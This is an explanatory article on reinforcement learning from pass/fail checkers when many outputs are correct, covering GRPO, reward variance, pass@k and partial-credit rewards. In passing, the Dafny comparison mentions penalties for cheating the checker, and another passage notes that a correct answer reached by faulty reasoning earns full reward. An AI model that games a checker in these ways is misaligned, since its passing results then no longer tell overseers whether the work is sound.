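# Reinforcement learning from a pass/fail checker when many outputs are correct

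## What does it mean to train on a checker that accepts many outputs?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using scores from a program rather than a human judge. This program, the checker (papers usually say "verifier"), returns 1 if a finished output is correct and 0 if it is not. The method suits mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, where a short program can check whether an output is correct. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used it to raise a model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% without giving the model any worked solutions to imitate. For mathematics, the checker compared the model's final answer, which the model had to put in a box, with the known answer. For programming, it ran the submitted code against test cases.

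Many such tasks have more than one correct output. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) point out that a theorem has many valid proofs, many programs meet the same specification, and a chess position may have several winning moves. They define a prediction as correct if it belongs to the input's set of correct answers. RLVR fits this definition. A verdict of 1 means that the output is in the set, but doesn't show which member it is or how many others exist.

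### Prompts, outputs and two tasks

A prompt is the text a model receives, and an output is the whole text it writes in reply, including any reasoning before the final answer. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability that depends on everything before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives the probability of the whole output. The policy, written π(y|x), is the model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs y for a prompt x. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the prompt as the situation and the entire output as a single action, so each output earns one reward.

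Two tasks come from ModeBench, a benchmark of problems with several correct solutions (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*). The coding task is to write a one-line Python function that takes a number n and returns a divisor of n other than 1 and n itself. The checker runs the function on 18, 82, 91 and 93. The number 18 has four such divisors (2, 3, 6 and 9) and the other three numbers have two each, so 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 different lists of return values pass. Many different programs produce each list.

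The mathematics task is to solve x/2 − 9 = −1 by choosing up to four operations from a menu and applying each to both sides. Adding 9 gives x/2 = 8, and doubling then gives x = 16. Doubling first gives x − 18 = −2, and adding 18 then gives x = 16. Doubling and then adding 9 twice also works. The benchmark certifies five routes for each equation at its easiest level.

### Three senses of "many"

"Many correct outputs" can mean different wordings of one solution, different routes to one answer, or different answers that all satisfy the task.

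Wordings are the most numerous and usually the least interesting. Take this function for the coding task:

`lambda n: 2 if n%2==0 else 7 if n%7==0 else 3`

Adding a space or a redundant pair of brackets changes the output without changing the solution. In ordinary mathematics training, the wording can vary far more. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (October 2026) used a checker that searches only the last 300 characters of a response for the answer. Responses can be up to 4,096 tokens long, and everything before those characters can vary freely as long as the answer is correct.

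The equation shows different routes to one answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case. The model writes a chain of reasoning, and a fixed rule extracts the answer from it. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it, so a problem with a single correct number can have an enormous set of correct outputs. Some of these routes are unsound. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines separate indicators for correct reasoning and a correct answer. The reward depends only on the answer, so a correct guess after a faulty argument earns the same reward of 1 as a valid derivation.

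Correct functions for the divisor task can return different answers. The function above returns 2, 2, 7 and 3 on the four test numbers. Another could return 9, 41, 13 and 31, and both lists satisfy the task equally well.

Where one sense stops and the next begins is partly a matter of choice. In Countdown, another ModeBench task, the goal is to make 18 from 3, 6 and 9. d'Aliberti and colleagues count 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 + 3 as one solution, and 9 × 6 ÷ 3 as another. In the Python task they compare only the return values, which puts the function above in the same group as this one:

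`lambda n: 2 if n<91 else 7 if n<92 else 3`

One function tests divisibility while the other only checks the size of n, so a programmer could reasonably call them different approaches. A distinct solution (papers often call it a "mode") is therefore a group of accepted outputs that count as the same under a stated rule, and the number of distinct solutions depends on that rule. When d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated their analysis with coarser rules, most of the effects of their own training method persisted, but the Python results were more sensitive to the choice of rule.

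### The success rate, and an example with 1,000 outputs

The accepted set for a prompt is the set of all outputs to which the checker gives a 1. The success rate, p, is the probability that one output sampled from the policy falls in that set:

p = sum of π(y|x) over all accepted outputs y

Because the reward is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for any other, the expected reward for a prompt is p. The basic RLVR objective is to maximise the average of p over the training prompts.

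The number of accepted outputs and their total probability are different quantities, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Suppose that a prompt has only 1,000 possible outputs, that the checker accepts m of them, and that the policy starts uniform, with probability 0.001 on each output. Then p = m/1000 and the two quantities move together. Once the policy stops being uniform, they come apart:

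| Accepted outputs, m | Probability the policy gives them | Success rate, p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 each (uniform policy) | 0.01 |
| 300 | 0.001 each (uniform policy) | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.03 each | 0.30 |
| 300 | 0.0001 each | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.30 on one, 0 on the other 299 | 0.30 |

No real language model starts with a uniform distribution over outputs. Its probabilities for different outputs vary by many orders of magnitude, so a huge accepted set can hold almost no probability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, shows one problem on which a single sample from the model passed the tests with probability 0.005, even though the number of programs that would have passed is practically unlimited. The uniform start is an idealisation that makes p depend only on m at the outset, so any later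 departure from m/1000 is due to training. Researchers use similar toy models. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) simulates a policy over 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct.

### The policy gradient

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that increases p. For any output, the gradient of π(y|x) equals π(y|x) times the gradient of log π(y|x). Summing over the accepted set gives

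∇p = E[ r(y) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

where r(y) is the checker's verdict and the expectation is over outputs sampled from the policy. This identity makes the method practical, because nobody needs to know the accepted set. It is enough to sample some outputs, run the checker on each, and average r(y) · ∇log π(y|x). That is the plain policy gradient, known as REINFORCE. Every accepted sample pushes up its own probability, and every rejected sample contributes nothing.

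Most methods subtract a baseline b from the reward. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the policy is therefore zero. The baseline usually makes the gradient estimate less noisy, and it gives rejected outputs a negative weight. The difference r − b is the simplest form of the advantage, which sets the direction and size of an output's update.

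In the 1,000-output example, let each output i have its own adjustable score zᵢ, and let its probability πᵢ be exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The gradient then has a simple form:

∂p/∂zᵢ = πᵢ (rᵢ − p)

With m = 100 and a uniform start, p is 0.1. The gradient is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 for each accepted output's score and −0.0001 for each rejected output's score. The 100 upward pushes add up to 0.09, and the 900 downward pushes add up to −0.09. The exact gradient is the same for all 100 accepted outputs. However, a sample of eight outputs contains only 0.8 accepted ones on average, and only those can receive a direct upward push. This difference between the exact gradient and a small sample is one source of diversity collapse, in which a policy's accepted outputs become concentrated on few distinct solutions.

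### GRPO and the penalty for leaving the base model

The most common RLVR algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO does without it: it samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's own average. The advantage of output i is

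Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The original experiments took their rewards from a learned scoring model, and DeepSeek-AI later applied the same formula to rule-based checks.

With verdicts of 0 and 1, the formula depends only on how many outputs in the group pass. If c of G pass, each accepted output gets an advantage of √((G − c)/c) and each rejected one gets −√(c/(G − c)). For a group of eight with two accepted, these are +1.73 and −0.58. With one accepted, they are +2.65 and −0.38, so a lone success is reinforced more strongly. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) As Plyusov and colleagues note, such a group provides no learning signal. Eight copies of one correct solution therefore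 get the same zero advantages as eight different correct solutions.

GRPO also limits how far the policy moves. Let ρᵢ be the output's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. For each group, the algorithm maximises

average of min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once an accepted output's probability has grown by a factor of 1 + ε, increasing it further does not raise the objective in that round. *DeepSeekMath* applies the ratio and the clip to each token separately. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the policy matches a reference model and grows as the two diverge. The reference is typically the base model, as it was before RLVR began, and the coefficient β sets how strongly the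 objective penalizes divergence from it.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model is often small. In the 1,000-output example with m = 100, a policy that spreads all its probability evenly over the accepted set has a divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.3 from its uniform start. DeepSeek-AI used β = 0.001 with 16 outputs per prompt. At that β, the penalty for this move would be 0.0023, while p would rise by 0.9. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so over a long run the penalty kept the policy close to a recent version of itself rather than to the original base model. Shao and colleagues had used β = 0.04 with 64 outputs per prompt, and the momentum study used β = 0.01 with eight.

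Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that some recent work drops the penalty. Among the other variants listed in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, while DAPO loosens the clipping and filters out prompts on which no sampled output succeeds. These changes alter the size of the updates and the choice of prompts, but none of them makes the reward distinguish one correct output from another.

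### Success over several attempts

A user or a search program can often sample more than once. The standard measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is accepted. One output fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent outputs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for a single prompt

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With m = 100 in the uniform example, pass@1 is 10% and pass@8 is 57%. On the problem that Codex solved with probability 0.005, the formula gives a pass@100 of 39%.

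Chen and colleagues adopted this measure together with unit tests, because comparing a program with one reference solution cannot account for the many programs that behave identically. On their 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Estimating p from a few samples and putting the estimate into the formula gives a biased result, so they instead draw n outputs (they used 200), count the c that pass, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no passing output.

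The average pass@k over several prompts can't be calculated from the average p alone. If p is 0 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, the average pass@8 is 42%, but putting the average p of 0.1 into the formula gives 57%. For any single prompt, pass@k depends only on p. A policy that spreads a probability of 0.3 over 300 accepted outputs has the same pass@8, 94%, as a policy that puts the whole 0.3 on one of them.

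### One-of-many learning

Researchers had already encountered inputs with many correct outputs in supervised learning, where a network learns to reproduce stored answers. In *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (2020), Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues tested a leading neural Sudoku solver trained only on puzzles with one solution. It solved 96% of puzzles with one solution but fewer than 25% of those with several. A Sudoku with 16 given digits can have up to 10,000 solutions, and two of them can differ in 61 cells. Nandwani and colleagues used the name "one-of-many learning" for the task of learning a function that returns any one correct output, given some of the correct outputs for each input.

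The paper's smallest example has two cells and two solutions, (0,1) and (1,0). Its networks fill in all cells at once and independently. Training such a network on both solutions pushes the predicted probability of each digit in each cell towards 50%, which makes the wrong grids (0,0) and (1,1) as likely as the right ones. On Sudokus with several solutions, training on every stored solution gave an accuracy of 9%, while discarding the training puzzles with several solutions gave 66%. A method called MinLoss, which trains towards whichever stored solution is closest to the network's current prediction, reached 77%, and letting a second network choose the target reached 82%. The methods ranked in the same order on N-Queens, the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, where accuracy on boards with several solutions rose from 55% to 80%.

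Later work confirms that the training target caused the failures, not the network's size. Daimi (2026), in *Proximal Targets*, trained a small network that repeatedly revises a draft grid. With one stored answer per puzzle as the target, it solved 96% of single-solution Sudokus and 2.5% of those with 2 to 64 solutions, and a network four times larger did no better. MinLoss raised the 2.5% figure to 98.3%, and training each revision towards the solution nearest to the current draft raised it to 98.8%. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) reports 100% on the 2020 Sudoku benchmark despite training on one randomly chosen solution per puzzle. Its network learns the constraints between cells, which are the same whichever solution it is trained on.

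Language models can in principle avoid the two-cell trap because they write in sequence. After writing 0 in one cell, a model can make 1 nearly certain in the next. Nandwani and colleagues also tried another loss, which maximises the logarithm of the total probability of the listed solutions. If the list is complete, that total is the success rate p, which RLVR also aims to raise. Their method needed the list in advance, whereas RLVR estimates the gradient of p from the checker's pass/fail results on the model's own outputs.

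## How does the number of accepted outputs change the variance of the reward?

A few pass/fail results give a useful estimate of the gradient only if they vary. The reward r is 0 or 1, so r² equals r, and the average of r² is also p. Subtracting the square of the average reward gives the variance:

Var(r) = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variance is zero if the policy always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. In the 1,000-output example, where the policy starts uniform and p = m/1000, the variance rises with the number of accepted outputs up to m = 500 and then falls.

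| Accepted outputs, m | Success rate, p | Variance | Standard deviation | Chance that a group of 8 contains both verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The last column gives the probability of a mixed group, 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, where p⁸ is the chance that all eight outputs pass and (1 − p)⁸ is the chance that all eight fail. Increasing the number of accepted outputs from one to ten makes a mixed group almost ten times as likely. Increasing it from 500 to 900 makes a mixed group less likely, even though the task is easier.

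The number m affects the variance only through p, so 300 accepted outputs with a probability of 0.0001 each give the same variance, 0.029, as 30 under the uniform policy. In this example the variance also equals the total upward push in the exact gradient, which was 0.09 for m = 100.

### Groups with a single verdict

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both verdicts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact update, leaving aside clipping and the penalty for leaving the reference model. Write s for ∇log π(y|x), the direction in parameter space that makes an output more likely. If c of G outputs pass, the update is

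σ × (average s of the accepted outputs − average s of the rejected outputs), where σ = √(c(G − c))/G

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight it is 0.5 if four outputs pass, 0.33 if one passes, and 0 if none or all pass. A group in which all outputs pass or all fail gives no update, because there is no difference in reward between its outputs. Eight failures suggest that p is low, but the update doesn't use that information. The plain policy gradient without a baseline also gives no update for an all-fail group, but it raises the probability of all eight outputs in an all-pass group.

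Groups in which every output gets the same verdict are common. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 problems from Big-Math, a mathematics dataset that records how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem in 64 attempts. At those success rates, 59% of groups of four, 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would have a single verdict. Bay and Yearick assume that no group size would produce mixed verdicts on 11.2% of the problems, because the model solved them either never or always. That is probably too pessimistic, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would fail all 64 attempts more than half the time.

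*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all-fail groups dominated early in the training of an 8-billion-parameter model, and that all-pass groups became more common as the model improved.

### A bound on the gradient

Unlimited sampling would not solve the problem, because the exact gradient shrinks as well. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved this for any reward between −1 and 1. Their theorem assumes that the model writes L tokens and chooses each one through a softmax, the exponential formula that turned scores into probabilities in the 1,000-output example. For a single prompt,

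length of the gradient of the expected reward ≤ 6 · L · γ · SD^(2/3)

SD is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. γ measures how sensitive the token scores are to the model's parameters, and is defined as the largest operator norm of the scores' Jacobian at any point in any output. With a checker, SD is √(p(1 − p)), so the bound goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Intuitively, the gradient is the average of (r − p)·∇log π(y|x). If r is nearly always close to p, this average must be small unless ∇log π(y|x) is very large, which the softmax prevents when γ is moderate.

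This is an upper limit, and often a loose one, so a large standard deviation allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one. In the 1,000-output example, L and γ both equal 1. With m = 1, the bound is 0.60 and the gradient's actual length is 0.001. With m = 500, the bound is 3.8 and the actual length is 0.016.

The theorem also concerns one prompt at a time. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient of a whole batch, which does not help a prompt whose contribution is much smaller than the others'. Razin and colleagues show that Proximal Policy Optimization has the same weakness at the start of each round of updates. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which strengthens weak signals in groups that contain both passes and failures. The theorem does not cover this division.

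Razin and colleagues then looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts for which rewards were low and hardly varied between outputs, and reinforcement learning did little for those prompts. Imitation training before reinforcement learning helped. On some datasets, imitating answers to 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after imitating answers to all the prompts.

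*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that low reward variance slows training with a learned reward model, regardless of how accurate the model is. By the same reasoning, a checker that never makes a mistake can be nearly useless for training a policy that almost never passes it, but work well for a stronger policy.

### How three methods weight a prompt

On average, the plain policy gradient, GRPO and MaxRL (from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*) all move the policy along ∇p for each prompt, but with different weights w(p). The plain gradient maximises the average of p, so its weight is 1. With very large groups, GRPO's weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p), so GRPO in effect maximises the average of that function. MaxRL aims to maximise the average of log p, whose derivative is 1/p.

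A finite sample cannot deliver the full 1/p, so MaxRL approximates it using pass@k. The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1)·∇p. Dividing it by k and adding up the results for k = 1 to T gives the weight

1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(T−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p

With T = 1 this is the plain gradient. As T grows, the weight on the gradient approaches 1/p, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MaxRL as a mixture of pass@k gradients. MaxRL requires only a small code change. Like GRPO, it subtracts the group's average reward, but it then divides by that average instead of by the standard deviation. With N outputs per prompt, this gives exactly T = N − 1. A group with no accepted output still produces no update.

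Small groups flatten GRPO's weights too. GRPO's weight at any group size is the average of σ over groups, divided by p(1 − p), which follows from combining Bay and Yearick's formula with the definition of w(p). The weights in the 1,000-output example are as follows.

| m | Plain gradient | GRPO, unlimited group | GRPO, group of 8 | MaxRL, unlimited group | MaxRL, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
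| 1 | 1 | 31.6 | 2.6 | 1,000 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 100 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 500 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 900 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At m = 1, a first success takes 1,000 draws on average, so nearly every group of eight contains no passing output. When one output passes, its advantage is 2.65, but it would be 31.6 if computed with the true mean and standard deviation instead of the group's. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, in general, among groups with both passing and failing outputs, GRPO underestimates the advantages of correct outputs on hard prompts, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

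GRPO, unlike MaxRL, also gives extra weight to prompts the model almost always gets right, as the last row shows. This difference had a large effect in a maze-navigation test, where a maze could have several valid paths. A model of about 3 million parameters trained with MaxRL on four outputs per maze outperformed one trained with RLOO on 128. RLOO is a version of the plain gradient whose baseline is the average reward of the other outputs. MaxRL with 16 outputs also outperformed GRPO with 128. Re:Max, a later method for keeping several solutions in use, builds on MaxRL.

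### Dropping the rescaling, or resampling the group

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, regard GRPO's uneven weights as a flaw, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. Without the division by the standard deviation, their variant, Dr. GRPO, returns the weight to 1. (It also stops dividing by the length of the output, which had softened the penalty on long wrong answers.)

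At normal group sizes this bias is modest. Bay and Yearick calculated how much of the total gradient on Big-Math goes to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%. With unlimited group size, the share is 13.9% without dividing by the standard deviation and 24.7% with it, but in a simulation with groups of eight the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. The simulation gave each of 6,000 prompts one adjustable parameter of its own, so it leaves out everything that a real model learns on one prompt and applies to another. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99 and Dr. GRPO to 0.88. Some of that gap may come from step size, since the standard deviation of a pass/fail reward is at most 0.5 and dividing by it lengthens every step.

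*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the division but discards single-verdict groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full of groups with both verdicts. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model with 16 outputs per prompt and added this step as the last of several changes. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME then rose from 42% to 50%.

Resampling requires extra generation. In the 1,000-output example with m = 1, the trainer would have to sample about 125 groups of eight to keep one. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the rule biases training towards prompts of middling difficulty, because it replaces a hard prompt instead of trying it more often. But the discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so on average resampling keeps the prompts' relative weights the same as in GRPO. It does change the size and noisiness of the batch's gradient. *Reinforce-Ada*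 instead draws more outputs for harder prompts, which makes them more likely to produce a mixed group.

The evidence for resampling is also mixed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it held back further improvement after about step 75. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove correct responses and leave inferior ones, but this fits poorly with a rule that discards only whole groups.

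Two other approaches are meant to avoid the waste. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IRDS*, choose the training problems in advance, based partly on an estimate of p(1 − p) from eight trial outputs. A problem with no successes in eight gets an estimate of 0.08, compared with 0.23 for one with four, so the method can still select a problem after eight failures. Zhou and colleagues keep the single-verdict groups and have a second language model compare the outputs in pairs. They report an average gain of 7.6% over ordinary RLVR on mathematics and coding benchmarks, and a saving of nearly half the generation compute. In an all-pass group, however, the second model's preferences determine which correct solutions become more likely.

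### Does partial credit help?

A reward with more than two values can distinguish between failing outputs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a graded reward with a binary one in Dafny, a programming language whose checker tries to prove that a program meets its specification on every input. The checker splits the proof into obligations, such as showing that an array index stays in range, and reports the ones it could not prove. The graded reward was the weighted fraction of obligations proved, plus 2 for a complete proof, minus penalties for cheating. The binary reward was 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise. The comparison used the same 35-billion-parameter model, training steps and settings for both rewards.

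| Task | Before training | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program and its proof | 66.1% | 71.0% | 93.5% |
| Add a proof to a correct program | 67.4% | 75.2% | 76.7% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the large gap in the first row to all-fail groups, whose outputs the graded reward can still rank. An initial success rate of 66% is compatible with many such groups if the average combines many tasks that the model nearly always solves with many that it nearly never does. The explanation fits the second row less well, because partial credit added only 1.5 points there even though the initial success rate was almost the same and there was plenty of room for improvement (Claude Opus 4.7 reached 95.4%).

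Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, describe another failure of binary reward, in a model that checks claims against source documents. With binary reward, the model made no progress in 350 steps, while a graded reward raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 64.9 to 69.0. They attribute the failure to vanishing advantages, but their results suggest another cause. At the initial success rate they give, about 0.37, more than 97% of groups of eight outputs contain both passes and failures, and GRPO's advantages in those groups are not small.

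Partial credit did not raise the success rate in an experiment on counterexamples. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) made false conjectures by dropping one hypothesis from each of a set of true theorems. For example, "every even perfect square is divisible by 4" is true, but it becomes false without "even", and infinitely many numbers, such as 9 and 25, disprove it. A 4-billion-parameter model had to produce a counterexample or answer NONE to indicate that none existed.

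The graded reward awarded up to 0.25 for satisfying the remaining hypotheses, 0.65 for violating the conclusion and 0.10 for correct formatting, and it deducted 0.30 for answering NONE. The simpler reward was 1 for violating the conclusion, −1 for an unreadable answer and 0 otherwise. Success rates on 201 unseen conjectures were 0.502 with the graded reward and 0.497 with the simpler one. On 347 true theorems, where NONE was the right answer, the model trained with the graded reward recognised 34% as true, compared with 65% for the other model. The gap averaged 33 points across four training runs. The gap was much smaller and less consistent when the models were asked directly whether the theorem was true.

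Partial credit helped much more with Dafny programs than with counterexamples, probably because a complete Dafny proof needs every obligation, so proving one more is usually progress. In the example about squares, 16 satisfies the remaining hypothesis and earns 0.35, including credit for formatting, but it is no closer to a counterexample than 4 or 36. The partial credit adds variance within the group without rewarding progress towards an accepted output. A shortage of successes does not explain the difference, because the counterexample model started with the lower success rate, 0.35, and should have had more all-fail groups. The simpler reward also had some variance in all-fail groups, because unreadable answers scored lower than readable ones.

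The damage to abstention follows from the same numbers. Every training conjecture was false, so NONE was always wrong there, and it earned −0.20 under the graded reward. Suppose three outputs in a group of four earn 0.35 for useless examples and the fourth is NONE. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives each useless example an advantage of +0.58 and NONE an advantage of −1.73, the same as if three outputs were correct and one were wrong. Under the simpler reward, all four would earn 0 and the group would produce no update. Zouak and colleagues attribute the damage to the credit for hypotheses, but their graded reward also included the deduction for NONE, which accounts for 0.30 of the 0.55 difference between the two answers. The experiment changed both the credit and the deduction at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

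## How many samples does it take to find one accepted output, or all of them?

The success rate p also determines how long a trainer must wait for a first accepted output. After a failed draw the search is back where it began, so the expected number of draws W satisfies W = 1 + (1 − p)W, and therefore

W = 1/p

Many searches take much longer than this average. By the pass@k formula, a 95% chance of at least one success takes

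n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

draws, or roughly 3/p when p is small. At p = 0.01 this is about 298 draws, three times the average wait, and at p = 0.1 it is 29.

GRPO learns from a prompt only when the sampled outputs include both a success and a failure. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each draw passes with probability p, the expected number of draws until both have appeared is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1. The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the policy solves 99% of the time takes as many draws on average as one that it solves 1% of the time. In the 1,000-output example with a uniform policy and 10 accepted outputs, the expected number is about 100, but a 95% chance of drawing at least one accepted output takes 299 draws.

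| Accepted outputs, m | Average wait for a success | Draws for a 95% chance of a success | Average wait for both verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 299 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 29 | 10.1 |
| 500 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 900 | 1.1 | 2 | 10.1 |

The sampler uses some of its checks on outputs it has already rejected. A search that tried each of the 1,000 outputs at most once, in random order, would need 1001/(m + 1) checks on average. That is about 500 checks for m = 1, half as many as the sampler needs, but 91 for m = 10 and 9.9 for m = 100. Avoiding repeats therefore helps much less once several outputs are correct.

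Groups of eight are far too small for the hard rows of the table. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with eight outputs per prompt, the share of groups in which every output failed peaked near 95% during the first 70 steps and was still around 20% after step 600. They kept the total number of outputs fixed but divided them unevenly among prompts, using each prompt's success rate in the previous pass through the data. They valued each prompt by multiplying the chance of a mixed group by p(1 − p)², which estimates how much one update would raise p and is highest at p = 1/3. Some hard prompts received 93 outputs, which at p = 0.01 raises the chance of a mixed group from 8% to 61%. Average scores on mathematics benchmarks rose by 2 to 4 points.

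### What one verdict reveals

The information in a verdict, measured in bits, is the binary entropy of p:

H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

If a sample is accepted with probability p, checking it gives an average of 1 bit of information at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. Like the variance of the reward, this average is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. At p = 0.01, an acceptance gives 6.6 bits, while a rejection, which happens 99 times out of 100, gives 0.014 bits.

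*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) notes that information from independent outputs adds up, so the pass/fail results for a group of eight carry at most 8 bits at p = 0.5 and 0.65 bits at p = 0.01. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that an output can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and still earn a single pass or fail. At 100,000 tokens, that result supplies only 0.00001 bits per token, even at p = 0.5.

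Entropy understates the value of an acceptance, however, because an accepted output is itself a usable answer, so finding one ends the search (Yueksel, 2026, *Verification with Transfer*). Yueksel also proves that, when searching with a checker alone, the chance of having a correct answer after n checks is at most the prior probability that the best n + 1 candidates include a correct one. The extra candidate is a final unchecked guess. If exactly one of 2^k equally likely answers is correct, certainty therefore takes 2^k − 1 checks, or 1,023 for a ten-bit answer. If one candidate could be correct in several of the possible cases, the best list is the one most likely to include a correct answer, and fewer checks may be enough.

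A trainer does not know p, the probability that a sample passes, and a run of failures leaves it quite uncertain. *REIN* (2026), a method for teaching models to abstain, uses groups of 16 and warns that a group without a success does not imply p = 0. The standard 95% upper limit on p after K failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/K), which is 0.31 for eight failures, 0.17 for 16 and 0.05 for 64. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression as a detectability threshold, so p must be at least 0.31 for a group of eight to contain a success 95% of the time.

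### Waiting times in a real dataset

Alam and colleagues trained models to turn security reports into standard identifiers, such as the code for an attack technique or a type of software weakness. To build a set of worked examples, they had an 8-billion-parameter model attempt each of 32,000 questions until it had two accepted outputs or had made 32 attempts. It produced 16,807 accepted outputs in 880,782 attempts, about one in 52.

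| Task | Attempts per question | Accepted outputs per question | Questions that reached 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack scenario to technique | 26.7 | 0.66 | 73.2% |
| Vulnerability to weakness type | 23.6 | 0.86 | 61.5% |

The averages of 26.7 and 23.6 attempts are too low because sampling stopped at 32 attempts. They also combine questions that finished early with questions that reached the limit. On the first task, 27% of questions finished early, after about 12 attempts and two accepted outputs each. These account for 0.54 of the 0.66 accepted outputs per question. The remaining questions had at most one each, so about 60% of all questions must have had none. For those, we know only that the first accepted output takes more than 32 attempts.

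With 12 outputs per prompt instead of eight, fewer groups earned no reward, but the average score on 12 security benchmarks did not improve. It was 53.9 rather than 56.0, though each figure comes from one training run, so the drop may be noise. In a third run, which scored 60.2, a slowly updated copy of the model received the correct answer to each question the model had failed and wrote a justification for it. The model then trained on the justifications that passed the checker and a quality filter, with the answer removed from the prompt.

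### Finding every distinct solution

Finding one accepted output is a much smaller job than finding all the distinct solutions. Suppose that m solutions share the success rate equally, so each has probability p/m. Once j of them have turned up, a draw finds a new one with probability p(m − j)/m, and the average wait for it is m/(p(m − j)). Adding these waits for j = 0 to m − 1 gives

expected draws = (m/p) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

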